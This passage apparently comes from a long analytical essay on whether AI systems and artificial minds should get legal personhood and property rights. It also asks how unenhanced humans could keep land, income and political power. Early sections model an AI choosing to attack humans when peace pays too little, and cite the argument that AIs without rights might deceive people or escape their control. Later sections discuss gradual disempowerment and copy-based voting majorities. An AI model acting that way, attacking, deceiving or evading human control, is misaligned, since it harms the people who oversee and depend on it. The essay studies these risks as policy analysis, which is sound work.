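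| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3 each | Humans 0, AI 4 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 4, AI 0 | 1 each |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

Now suppose that the two sides trade and each gains 0.5 a year. If both value a steady 0.5 a year at 5 today, lasting peace is worth 8 to each of them, and a surprise attack is still worth only 4 because it ends the trade. An AI has little reason to trade unless it can keep its pay and enforce its contracts, so trade depends on economic rights. Salib and Goldstein think that a simple right not to be harmed, like the protection some animals have, would have little effect. In a shorter version for Lawfare, they point out that corporations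 and nation-states already hold the rights they propose.

Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*. An AI that has goals of its own but no lawful way to pursue them has a reason to deceive people or escape their control. If it can earn and spend money, it has something to lose by breaking the law.

Trade makes peace possible in the example but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Peace therefore requires each side to trust the other, and people may have trouble trusting an AI if they can't tell what it wants.

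The peace also depends on humans having something worth buying. If trade brings the AI only 0.05 a year, that trade is worth 0.5 today, so lasting peace is worth 3.5 and attacking is worth 4. This is a serious problem for the argument, because human work could become nearly worthless to machines in the same economy where they are strong enough to win. Human landowners would still have land to offer, but an attacker could take it.

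In an earlier version of the article, Salib and Goldstein concede that these rights are "not a panacea" and that conflict could still arise in many ways. They also consider imposing legal duties directly on AI, which they think would require giving it economic rights. This argument is convincing for fines and damages, because an AI that owns nothing cannot pay them.

### The case against

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to today's most advanced AI would be unjustified and disastrous. They think that human-like rights require consciousness, and that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even a conscious AI might have the wrong kind of consciousness, because advanced systems increasingly work as swarms, with no clear individual to hold the rights. They recommend keeping natural persons in control.

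One reply is that corporations own property without being conscious. Salib and Goldstein want economic rights for AI because they expect humans to benefit, so their argument does not depend on what AI deserves. The problem of swarms is harder to dismiss. If an artificial person with $1 million makes 999 copies of itself, someone has to decide whether they each own $1,000 or the original owns everything, and who must repay the original's debts. Rules like those in company law for dividing a firm might work here, although an artificial person could divide much faster than a firm does, and into many more parts.

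A more important objection for the argument about low-need persons is that they could accumulate property. Economic rights might persuade artificial persons not to seize land by force, but would also let them buy it. Humans would then be safer from violence but more likely to be outbid. A legislature could try to avoid this by letting such persons own property but limiting how much.

### Owners that never die

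English kings tried to limit what monasteries could own. A medieval lord earned money when a tenant died. The heir paid him a fee, and the lord managed the land if the heir was a child and took it back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost this income for good. Lawyers called this kind of ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand".

Edward I's statute of 1279 barred religious houses from acquiring more land and allowed the lord to seize any land they took in breach of it. A statute of 1290 made it easier for landholders to sell but kept the bar on sales to the Church. The Crown soon began selling exemptions, which made the ban more like a tax. Donors also evaded the ban by giving land to friends who held it for a monastery's benefit, until Parliament banned this too in 1391.

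In the 1530s, monasteries still held perhaps a quarter of England's farmland. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses and took their property. He sold most of it, largely to people who were already well off, and landless villagers gained very little. So the state could break up even very old holdings, but it did so more than 250 years after the first statute, when the king needed money and the owners had no army.

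Legislators also limited early business corporations. A New York law of 1811 let manufacturers form companies without a special act of the legislature, but capped each company's capital at $100,000 and its lifetime at 20 years. The first Bank of the United States closed the same year, after Congress declined by a single vote in each house to renew its 20-year charter.

Most of these limits disappeared because companies could register elsewhere. In the late nineteenth century New Jersey allowed companies to own shares in one another, and it attracted so many of them that other states, including Delaware, relaxed their own laws. Argentina faces similar pressure now. Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* quotes Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, who told senators that founders leave the country because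 Delaware's laws suit them better. A limit on what artificial persons may own would probably fail too unless it applied wherever they did business, or at least wherever they bought land. Limits on land are easier to enforce than limits on other wealth because land can't be moved to another jurisdiction.

Milei thinks ordinary company law is enough. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had compared AI-run companies to the Dutch East India Company. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei replied that the Dutch company had an army and state-granted powers, whereas a court could dissolve an AI-run company or seize its assets. He added that someone cheated by an AI would be better off with a company to sue. This is a good answer to the worry about fraud, but it doesn't address accumulation, because a court has no reason to act against a company that obeys the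 law and buys a little more land every year.

### How long do companies last?

Few companies last long, even though they don't die of old age. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton, West and Bettencourt studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared from the records within a decade of going public. A company's risk of disappearing in the next year did not depend on its age and was similar across industries. At that rate, only about one in a thousand would be left after a century.

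Artificial persons might not last either, since they would face competitors and could become obsolete. That makes it less likely that any single one would stay rich for centuries. But most of the companies disappeared because another company bought them or merged with them, so their factories and patents still belonged to companies. A group can keep its wealth while its members come and go, and the group's share is what matters to unenhanced humans.

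Corporations have grown enormously without pushing humans out, because humans own them. A company that reinvests all its profits for thirty years makes its shareholders richer, whereas an artificial person that did the same would enrich only itself. Monasteries are a closer parallel because they had no shareholders, but they still had to feed human monks.

### Augmented humans already have rights

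Augmented humans are already legal persons. A law that stopped one of them from buying a farm because she needed 18% less food than her neighbours would breach the principle, found in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and many constitutions, that all human beings have equal rights. Governments could tax her or limit the size of everyone's farm, but a rule only for people with her alteration would create a hereditary lower class if her children had it too.

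To keep this situation from arising, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty in 2002 against human cloning and inheritable genetic alterations. They feared that altered people might see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary humans might attack first. They also argued that human rights depend on membership of the human species, so a new species would threaten the foundation of those rights.

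The treaty was aimed at changes that children inherit, so a drug that lowered an adult's appetite would have remained legal. It also would not have settled the status of a child whose parents broke the rules, and it would be unjust to punish the child for what the parents did.

James Hughes objected to the proposal in *Humanism for personhood* (2004). He argued that rights should depend on the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience, not on biology, and compared people who tie rights to species with those who once denied them to women and Africans. His view fully protects augmented humans. But he would extend rights to any person, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine", so anyone who accepts his argument would find it hard to deny property to an artificial mind that could think and feel. The view of Annas and his co-authors makes it easy to deny property to such a mind, but it also leaves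 the rights of heavily altered humans in doubt.

A rule based on species would also need a definition of "human". American law had none when *Biotechnology at the Margins of Personhood* (Glenn, 2003) examined the question. In 1998 the biologist Stuart Newman and the activist Jeremy Rifkin applied for a patent on a creature that would be part human and part chimpanzee, to provoke a debate. The patent office refused, partly because the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, forbids owning humans. It had to decide that the creature was too close to human without a legal test of what counted as too close.

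### Could augmentation create a higher moral status?

Some philosophers have asked whether augmented humans might deserve more than equal rights. Allen Buchanan thinks they would not, because anyone who can reason about what to do and be held accountable for it is a person, and all persons have the same moral status. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and nobody concludes that better reasoners have stronger rights. On his view, someone who reasoned better than any living human would be an enhanced person with the same moral status as everyone else.

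Thomas Douglas doesn't think this settles the matter. He distinguishes between strong and weak thresholds. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement changes status. Beyond a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it, but very large ones might. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, illustrates a weak threshold with a language school. Students in the intermediate Spanish class vary in ability. A small improvement leaves them in that class, but a large enough one moves them to the advanced class. All living humans could be equal in status under either kind of threshold, so their equality isn't evidence for one over the other.

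Buchanan also asks how anyone could rank higher than persons, who already have rights that others must not violate. Jeff McMahan answers that these rights have limits. Most people would accept sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town. If saving 1,000 people is enough to justify one death, it might take saving 10,000 to justify the death of someone with a higher status. Ordinary humans would then be the ones to sacrifice in an emergency.

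Buchanan's best argument is that nobody has described a capacity that would earn this higher status. Agar replies that only beings who had the capacity could understand it, much as a sheep can't understand what makes someone a person. This may be true, but Agar could give the same reply even if no higher status existed. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings, because their needs would take precedence over ours. Douglas is less worried. He argues that stronger protection for some beings could make ordinary humans less secure without making the overall distribution of protection worse.

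None of this gives special status to people who merely need less. Eating 18% less does not make anyone better at reasoning or more accountable, so even a weak threshold would leave them equal to everyone else. But equal status does not always mean equal shares. In a famine, a fair ration might be smaller for them than for their neighbours, because they need less food to stay alive.

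## Could persons who need less gain political power?

An upload who moves to a town with 10,000 human voters has one vote, like everyone else. But suppose the law also gives a vote to each of the upload's copies, and every one of them makes another copy each month. Artificial voters then become the majority in just over a year:

| Months | Artificial voters | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
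| 6 | 64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 45% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 62% |

The humans would have little warning. They still hold 91% of the votes after ten months, and most towns go years between elections.

Low running costs make it affordable to add voters by copying artificial minds. If each copy costs 50 cents an hour to run, someone could add 10,000 voters for a 13-hour polling day for $65,000. A one-year residency requirement would raise the cost to about $44 million, although the copies could work during that year to cover it.

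Artificial voters copied from one person would probably start with the same opinions, but those copied from many different people might be as divided as humans are. Human voters could then decide close elections. Artificial voters would be more likely to agree on questions that affect them all, such as who may buy land. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a large digital majority would control both welfare payments and the system of property rights.

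Shulman and Bostrom suggest several remedies. People who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. The state could issue a limited number of permits for new minds, or make creators post a bond large enough to cover the new mind's needs. They test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans. They think societies would restrict human reproduction too if anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes.

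In the town, sharing one vote among 16,384 copies would restore the human majority at once. But a copy that had lived separately for thirty years would still have only a tiny fraction of a vote, because someone else had decided to make the copies. The rule covers only copies, so a company could train thousands of slightly different minds and claim a full vote for each. A limit on all new voters would prevent this.

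The simplest way to block this route is to refuse artificial minds the vote, as Moravec expected. Numbers alone do not guarantee power. In the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and have no vote. But such arrangements can collapse, as white minority rule did in South Africa.

Augmented humans can already vote, but population growth would add little to their voting power for a long time. If they made up 1% of voters and their number grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, they would need about 460 years to become half of all voters.

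### Could artificial minds have a stronger claim to resources?

Denying artificial minds the vote is harder to defend if they are conscious and their interests matter as much as ours. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such minds could even have stronger claims to resources than humans do, because they could get more wellbeing from the same amount. They call a mind with this ability a *super-beneficiary*.

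The simplest argument that persons who need less could make is that the same supplies would keep more of them alive. Suppose the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. In a shortage, that energy could provide either one month of life for the human or a total of 120 months for the digital minds. Each mind's low needs therefore strengthen the whole group's claim to the energy.

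Designers might also create minds that enjoy life more. Human pleasures fade with boredom and satiety. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can end someone's chance of having children, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much. A digital mind wouldn't have to share these limits. It could also use extra money to run on faster hardware and fit more experience into each year, whereas a rich human can't buy many extra years of life.

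The argument about pleasure is speculative, since nobody knows how to build such a mind or measure what it feels. The argument about cost assumes only that a month of a digital mind's life matters as much as a month of a human's. That is still a large assumption, and it may be false for a mind that isn't conscious.

### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. He used it against utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total wellbeing, because the theory seems to require everyone to give the monster everything. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would want humans to give all their resources to super-beneficiaries and would let humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

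Many people would take this as a reason to reject utilitarianism. One alternative is that people have rights, so nobody has to give away everything they own, and others may not take it. Such rights protect private property better than they protect public budgets. Suppose a town pays each of its 10,000 residents a basic income of $20,000 a year, or $200 million in total. If a million artificial persons move in and qualify for equal payments, the same budget gives everyone $198 a year, which might be enough for an artificial person to live on but would not be enough for a human.

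Another reply is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", in the philosopher Jan Narveson's phrase. On this view, humans have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and may have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm people who already exist. But this reply no longer applies once super-beneficiaries exist.

Humans could also claim a right to favour their own community, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this would exclude every artificial mind. A mind that had advised the town council for years might belong to the community more than a human on another continent does. They also ask whether favouring humans over minds with equal moral status would resemble racial supremacy. A theory that bases people's shares on their bargaining power would avoid that question, but it would protect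 humans only while they had that power.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and humans could still be very rich if digital minds made the economy vastly larger. But total output would have to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01% of it matched what humans have today. Land is a bigger problem because it can't grow as output can. A 0.01% share of the Earth's land would be about half the size of Belgium, so humans would need a much larger share of the Earth than of everything else.

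### Would minds with human values look after humans?

Artificial minds could give humans a low priority without having strange or hostile values. Health services already refuse some very expensive treatments because the money would help more patients elsewhere. An upload of a kind and conscientious health official might reason the same way about biological humans. If keeping one human alive cost as much as keeping a thousand uploads alive, it might support the humans already living but discourage them from having children.

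But people value more than efficiency. They look after their grandparents and pay to protect rare species. Shulman and Bostrom mention the white rhino and the British royal family as expensive minorities that many people think it acceptable to protect. Uploads might likewise want to support the humans they came from, and would be more likely to if it cost a tiny fraction of their income than if it meant giving up many uploads' lives.

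### How much influence can money buy?

Artificial persons without votes could still spend money on politics if the law let them keep what they earned. The evidence that money changes policy is mixed. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes in American policy. Once they accounted for the views of wealthy people and interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no effect. But a later study of the same proposals found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of them. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, a much smaller advantage than the original result suggests.

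Money seems to buy access more reliably. In an experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings, and told only some offices that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when their offices had been told. A meeting gives a donor a chance to shape details that most voters never hear about, though it doesn't guarantee a vote.

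AI companies and their investors are already spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates in the 2026 elections who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The donors disagree about regulation, so some of their spending probably cancels out.

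These donors are humans and companies that humans own, but artificial persons could spend on a similar scale. If a million artificial minds could keep the $22 billion a year that they would otherwise earn for shareholders, 1% of it would be $220 million. They might not need to be legal persons to spend money on politics, because an AI might run a corporation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that corporations may spend unlimited amounts on election advertising that they don't coordinate with a candidate.

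As with saving, needing less would matter mainly at low incomes, where a human has nothing left to donate after paying for food and rent.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

Humans could lose political power even if artificial minds never voted or owned anything. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money through their work and taxes, and because they can threaten those in power through elections or revolt. If AI replaced their labour, the first reason would disappear and the second might weaken.

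Suppose better schooling would raise a worker's income from $50,000 to $60,000 a year, and the government taxes the increase at 40%. The government would collect an extra $4,000 a year. If machines do the work for less than she needs to live on, her schooling brings in no extra tax, even though she might enjoy it just as much. Drago and Laine expect a government in that position to rely on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to fund schools. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A large rise in that share would be an early sign that they were right.

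In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument about a process they called *gradual disempowerment*, which no AI has to plan. In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI takes over work and economic decisions, produces much of the culture that shapes what people want, and runs an efficient bureaucracy in which citizens have little say. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, people with no economic power have less influence over the state, which can then do less to protect their incomes.

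### Do oil states neglect their citizens?

Governments that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test, because they need less tax from their people. Ross (2014) reviewed the research in *What have we learned about the resource curse?* and concluded that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power, increases some kinds of corruption and helps trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

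Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, however, found no evidence of a resource curse in data from 1800 to 2006 after controlling for fixed differences between countries. Andersen and Ross replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil fields that foreign companies had controlled. If they are right, oil harms democracy when the government collects most of the income. That fits Drago and Laine's argument fairly well, since a government still needs taxpayers when a foreign company gets most of the oil income.

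Countries with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2024) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states provide welfare when they fear that opponents might overthrow the whole system, as Oman's rulers did in the 1960s and 1970s.

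Other Gulf states have paid citizens by giving them government jobs. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that in 2001 most of these states employed over 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the UAE employed 90%. These governments could have spent less on their citizens, so they were probably buying loyalty as well as work.

Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that democracy declined after countries discovered oil, but generally not where it was already strong. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* adds Canada and Denmark to the exceptions. It also cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich dictatorships in Latin America were more likely to become democracies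 than those without oil. He argues that rich people have less to fear from democracy when oil can pay for public services. Revenue from AI might reassure them in the same way.

Drago and Laine do not think fear of revolt would protect people for long after AI replaced their labour. A government could return to repression once the danger had passed, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. Oil states show what can happen when a government needs less tax from its people, but not what happens when it needs nothing from them, because they still need human police, soldiers and oil workers. They also have to prepare for the day their oil runs out, a problem that governments relying on AI would not have.

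### Why did elites extend the vote?

If elites shared power only because they needed workers and soldiers, the right to vote might not outlast that need. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why rulers gave up power and found several practical motives. Most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars, when governments wanted large armies and higher taxes and had to offer something in return. Industrial economies also needed educated workers, who had more bargaining power.

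Fear of revolution may have mattered too. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel thinks this fear was probably not the main cause, partly because countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is weak evidence, since crowds and strikes can bring down a government even when few citizens own guns. He also studied only changes that rulers had started or helped along, which leaves out the cases where revolt mattered most.

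The need for soldiers doesn't fully explain who holds political power either. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893, when the country was not at war. Swiss men served in a mass army for generations, but Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Britain and the United States stopped conscripting soldiers without taking the vote away from the men they no longer needed. Retired people in most democracies receive large pensions, partly because they vote.

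These cases suggest that a right can outlast the reasons for granting it. But they all come from countries where most adults still worked and paid taxes. Retired people also have children and grandchildren who work, and nearly everyone else expects to retire. Citizens the economy no longer needed at all would have neither advantage.

### Would all humans lose power, or only most of them?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a few humans would probably keep control. People who owned capital would still receive its income, and humans could tax any wages that artificial minds earned. The essay's guess is that, if AI systems did what their operators wanted, extreme concentration of power among a few people would be about ten times as likely as all humans losing power. The politicians and executives in charge could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control and,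 if so, would have a strong reason to cooperate to prevent it.

Defenders of the broader argument reply that people can keep formal power without real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he does not decide how the government spends them. A shareholder might similarly receive dividends from a company whose AI managers he cannot understand or direct. The comparison is imperfect because British kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after he fought a civil war to keep his.

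If the essay is right, most people could still lose nearly all their influence. People with jobs can recover from losing their savings, but those who live entirely on dividends or state benefits depend on the government's continued protection. The essay suggests that everyone could have a personal AI to represent their political interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* counters that millions of separate AIs with different goals might fail to act together, while a large company or a state can pursue one plan.

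Jedlička raises a different objection, that these scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another, but say little about the strikes, protests and new political movements that might reverse them. Voters might also force governments to act years before AI could make them powerless, if enough of them believed this was about to happen.

Timing matters because some forms of resistance work only while the people resisting are needed. Dockers can stop a country's trade by striking, but not after machines unload every ship. A movement that waited until machines did most of the work might no longer be able to use strikes and have only votes left.

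## What could protect unenhanced humans?

Voters who expected artificial minds to take their jobs could pass protections while employers still needed human labor. Korinek's 2018 slides list three options: a regular income that covers a human's needs, property that humans may not sell, and policies that steer technology. Other proposals include taxing or banning copies and giving everyone access to enhancement. Governments have tried measures similar to most of these, though for other reasons.

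### Land that people may not sell

Humans start out owning the land. If the law stopped them from selling it to AI entities, they could keep living on it and farming it however expensive land became. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation", and think it may be necessary because impatience and high bids would otherwise lead many owners to sell. Energy is different because people use it up, so each person would need a permanent right to a certain amount every year.

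The closest real case is Native American land. Tribes owned most reservations collectively until Congress passed the Dawes Act in 1887. It let the president divide a reservation into private plots, usually of 40 to 160 acres. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, and the owner could use it but not sell it. After that, the owner could sell it to anyone.

Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy of dividing tribal land into private plots, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. The government had classed about 60 million of the lost acres as "surplus" and opened them to settlers and companies instead of dividing them into plots. Another 27 million were lost after Congress made it easier to sell plots or take them out of trust early.

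Many of the people who lost those 27 million acres did so because of poverty or taxes, not because a good price tempted them. Some sold because they had no other way to support themselves. From 1906, the secretary of the interior could declare owners "competent" and end the trust without asking them, which made their land taxable. Many then lost it at auction because they had not paid taxes they did not know they owed. The Dawes Act is therefore better evidence that poor people lose land they can sell than that impatient people do, and humans whose wages had collapsed would be poor too.

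Keeping land in common ownership seems to have protected people better than dividing it into plots. *Land Titles and Dispossession* (Akee 2019) compares two Minnesota reservations, White Earth, which the government divided into plots, and Red Lake, which it did not. Home ownership fell sharply at White Earth relative to Red Lake, and many people at White Earth gave up their own farms for wage work. The study covers only this pair of reservations, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

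The policy probably also caused deaths. *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy* (Miller, Shane and Snipp, 2024) compares women who received plots at different ages, and estimates that the policy raised the share of their children who died by a little less than 20%. A second comparison, between tribes, suggests that it raised mortality among people under 25 by about a third. But both estimates end in 1910, before any plot had completed its 25 years in trust, and they include the effects of pressure to give up tribal life, so land sales can explain only part of the deaths.

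### What a ban on selling costs

Banks rarely lend against land they cannot seize, so an owner who can't sell may also be unable to borrow for a house or a tractor. Heirs can't sell the land and split the money, so they share it, and their own heirs later do the same. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) report in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* that the average plot still in trust has 13 claimants. They cite a 40-acre plot that had 439 owners in 1987, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent.

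When Congress ended the policy in 1934, it left the remaining plots in trust indefinitely. Saleable plots therefore lie next to plots that owners can't freely sell. Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to compare plots within areas two miles across, where the soil and terrain were similar. Saleable plots were 13% more likely to be developed and had 35% more land under crops. In an earlier version of the study, they roughly estimated that the right to sell adds $973 to $4,765 to the value of an acre.

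Common ownership may avoid some of this cost. Since 1974, land that tribes own collectively has developed about as fast as plots that can be sold, even though tribes can't freely sell their land either. One reason may be that ownership of tribal land isn't divided among dozens of heirs when someone dies.

Leasing can also recover much of the lost value. In the nineteenth century, the government divided the area around Palm Springs, California, into a chessboard of mile-wide squares, which it gave alternately to a railway and the Agua Caliente tribe. Owners of the tribe's squares could not easily sell them or lease them for more than five years, so developers built little there. *Checkerboards and Coase* (Akee, 2009) found that in 1960 the homes on the tribe's land were worth 19% as much as homes on the other squares.

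Congress had by then allowed leases of up to 99 years and made the land easier to sell. By 2004, homes on land still in trust were worth about 92% as much as neighbouring homes. About half of the homes on the tribe's original squares were still on trust land, so landowners had not needed to sell to attract builders. But Palm Springs is a wealthy resort, and long leases might help owners of remote pasture much less.

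Humans could likewise lease land to artificial minds instead of selling it. But a landowner who collected 99 years' rent in advance and spent it would leave her grandchildren little more than if she had sold the land. A yearly rent that rose with the land's value would protect them better. The law would also have to stop artificial minds from buying land through human front men, much as donors once used friends to evade mortmain laws.

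### An income paid from rent

A ban on selling land doesn't help people who have none. A government could support them by taxing landowners and sharing out the money.

Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing fixed factors, such as land, because a tax cannot reduce their supply. Suppose the landlord of the bakery's corner site collects $50,000 a year for the land alone, and the government takes $20,000 of it. She can't pass the tax on to the baker, who already pays as much as the site is worth to anyone, and she would still owe it if she left the site empty. The baker therefore keeps using the site and makes as much bread as before. A tax on ovens, by contrast, would lead bakers to buy fewer ovens and make less bread.

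If buyers want a 5% return, the tax cuts the value of the landlord's site from $1 million to $600,000, so landowners have a strong reason to fight it. The government also has to value the land separately from the building, because a tax on buildings would discourage people from putting them up. A tax on power plants or chips would likewise discourage people from making them.

Korinek and Stiglitz compare such payments to insurance. Workers would have wanted insurance against machines that could replace them, but nobody sold it when it would still have been cheap. With perfect insurance, the people who gained from AI would have compensated those who lost. A government that redistributes the gains does roughly what that insurance would have done.

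The payment would have to follow the prices of what unenhanced humans buy. Suppose a household receives $20,000 and spends half of it on housing, energy and food, and half on other things. If the first half triples in price and the second half gets 90% cheaper, the household needs $31,000 to buy the same things. But if housing, energy and food make up only 10% of all spending in an economy full of machines, average prices fall by 61%, and a payment linked to them would drop to $7,800.

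Giving humans a fixed share of rent would avoid most of this problem, because the payment would rise as land became more expensive. The share might not have to be large. In the example based on Korinek's model, 1.45% of the rent was enough to support the original population, though the share would probably have to be larger in a real economy.

### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income. The fund held $83 billion, or more than $110,000 per resident, when Fortune (2025) reported on it.

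People do not seem to stop working because of Alaska's dividend. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a combination of other states chosen to resemble it. They found no effect on total employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. This is weak evidence about how people would respond to a payment large enough to live on. But whether people stopped working would matter less if machines did most of the work.

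Politicians have cut the payment repeatedly. For decades, a formula in state law set the amount. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later (Alaska Department of Law, *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto*, 2017). It ruled that, unless voters amended the constitution, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding" (quoted by iNFOnews). The 2017 payment was $1,100 instead of more than $2,300 (Alaska Public Media, *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half*, 2017).

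In 2026, Alaska's governor proposed a dividend of about $3,600, while the state House's first draft budget included none (KMXT, *The Alaska House's draft budget has no PFD. Here's what that means*, 2026). In April, House members voted 23 to 17 for about $1,500 instead of the roughly $3,800 the formula would have given, according to a legislator who opposed the cut (Alaska Watchman, 2026). Residents eventually received $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

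A family of four therefore received $10,400 less than under the formula. That is 21% of a $50,000 income but 2% of a $500,000 income. Economists had told legislators that cutting the dividend was like a tax that hits poor people hardest.

The state kept this money for its budget, which also pays for Alaskans' schools and roads, so no stronger group took it from them. Even so, a popular payment that went to nearly every voter fell to a third of what the law had promised. The fund itself fared much better because Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the principal. An income from rent would probably need similar protection for both the payments and the fund.

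### Taxing copies or banning them

Hanson thought that voters who faced competition from uploads would demand a ban on copying, and that politicians should tax the copies instead. The tax would slow the growth of total wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than it would without uploads. The government could then compensate the people who lost out. He admitted that politicians often fail to make such deals, partly because it is hard to identify who has lost.

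The example based on Korinek's model compares a tax on copies with a tax on rent. It assumes that the human population stays at 1, humans own all the land, and each machine needs 0.1. The copy tax in the table is also 0.1 per machine.

| | No tax | Copy tax | Rent tax of 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 655 | 64 | 655 |
| Output | 94 | 19 | 94 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Rent left for landowners | 28 | 5.6 | 22 |
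| Human wage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both taxes raise the same amount, but the copy tax eliminates nine tenths of the machines and most of the output. It also doubles the human wage, but the higher wage is still only a fifth of what a human needs. A copy tax of 0.6 would keep out every machine, as a ban would.

The copy tax results in fewer machines, and so fewer potential rivals for land and political power, an advantage the table leaves out. A government that doubted it could control 655 machines might prefer 64 and accept the lower output.

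Hanson noted that a tax on copies would take money from poor uploads and give it to relatively rich humans. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise, because groups that a society keeps apart are more likely to rebel.

A ban may only delay copying, since another country could allow it. Hanson argued that delay could also make the change more sudden and unequal. Computers would get cheaper during the delay, so the first few uploads could fill most jobs with their copies before anyone else had a chance. His argument applies less well to artificial minds that companies design and already sell. In that case, delay might give people time to buy shares or pass a tax on rent.

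Competition between countries also weakens taxes. If one country charges $1 for each machine hour and another charges nothing, an insurance company in the first can avoid the tax by having its customers' questions answered in the second. It would help to tax the work where customers use it, as countries do with sales taxes. Small copies would be harder to find, because some agents use so little power that they could run unnoticed in someone's home, whereas a large data centre needs its own grid connection.

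The closest precedents come from immigration. Canada charged Chinese immigrants a head tax of $50 from 1885 and $500 from 1903, about two years' wages for a labourer. About 82,000 people paid it. The tax raised about $23 million but did not satisfy opponents of Chinese immigration, and in 1923 Canada replaced it with a nearly complete ban. A similar American ban failed to help most of the white workers it was supposed to protect.

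A minimum wage for humans would not help if machines were cheaper. A company that can buy a machine hour for 50 cents will not hire a person at $7.50 an hour. Extending the minimum wage to artificial persons would remove their price advantage, but would give them $7 an hour more than they need, which they could spend on land. A tax of $7 per machine hour would cost employers the same as extending the minimum wage, but the government could give the money to humans.

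### Steering technology and sharing enhancement

Governments could also encourage inventions that make people more productive instead of replacing them. In the rough model from the essay on horses, human wages hold up if people's tools improve at least a third as fast as autonomous machines. Public research might keep the tools improving at least that fast.

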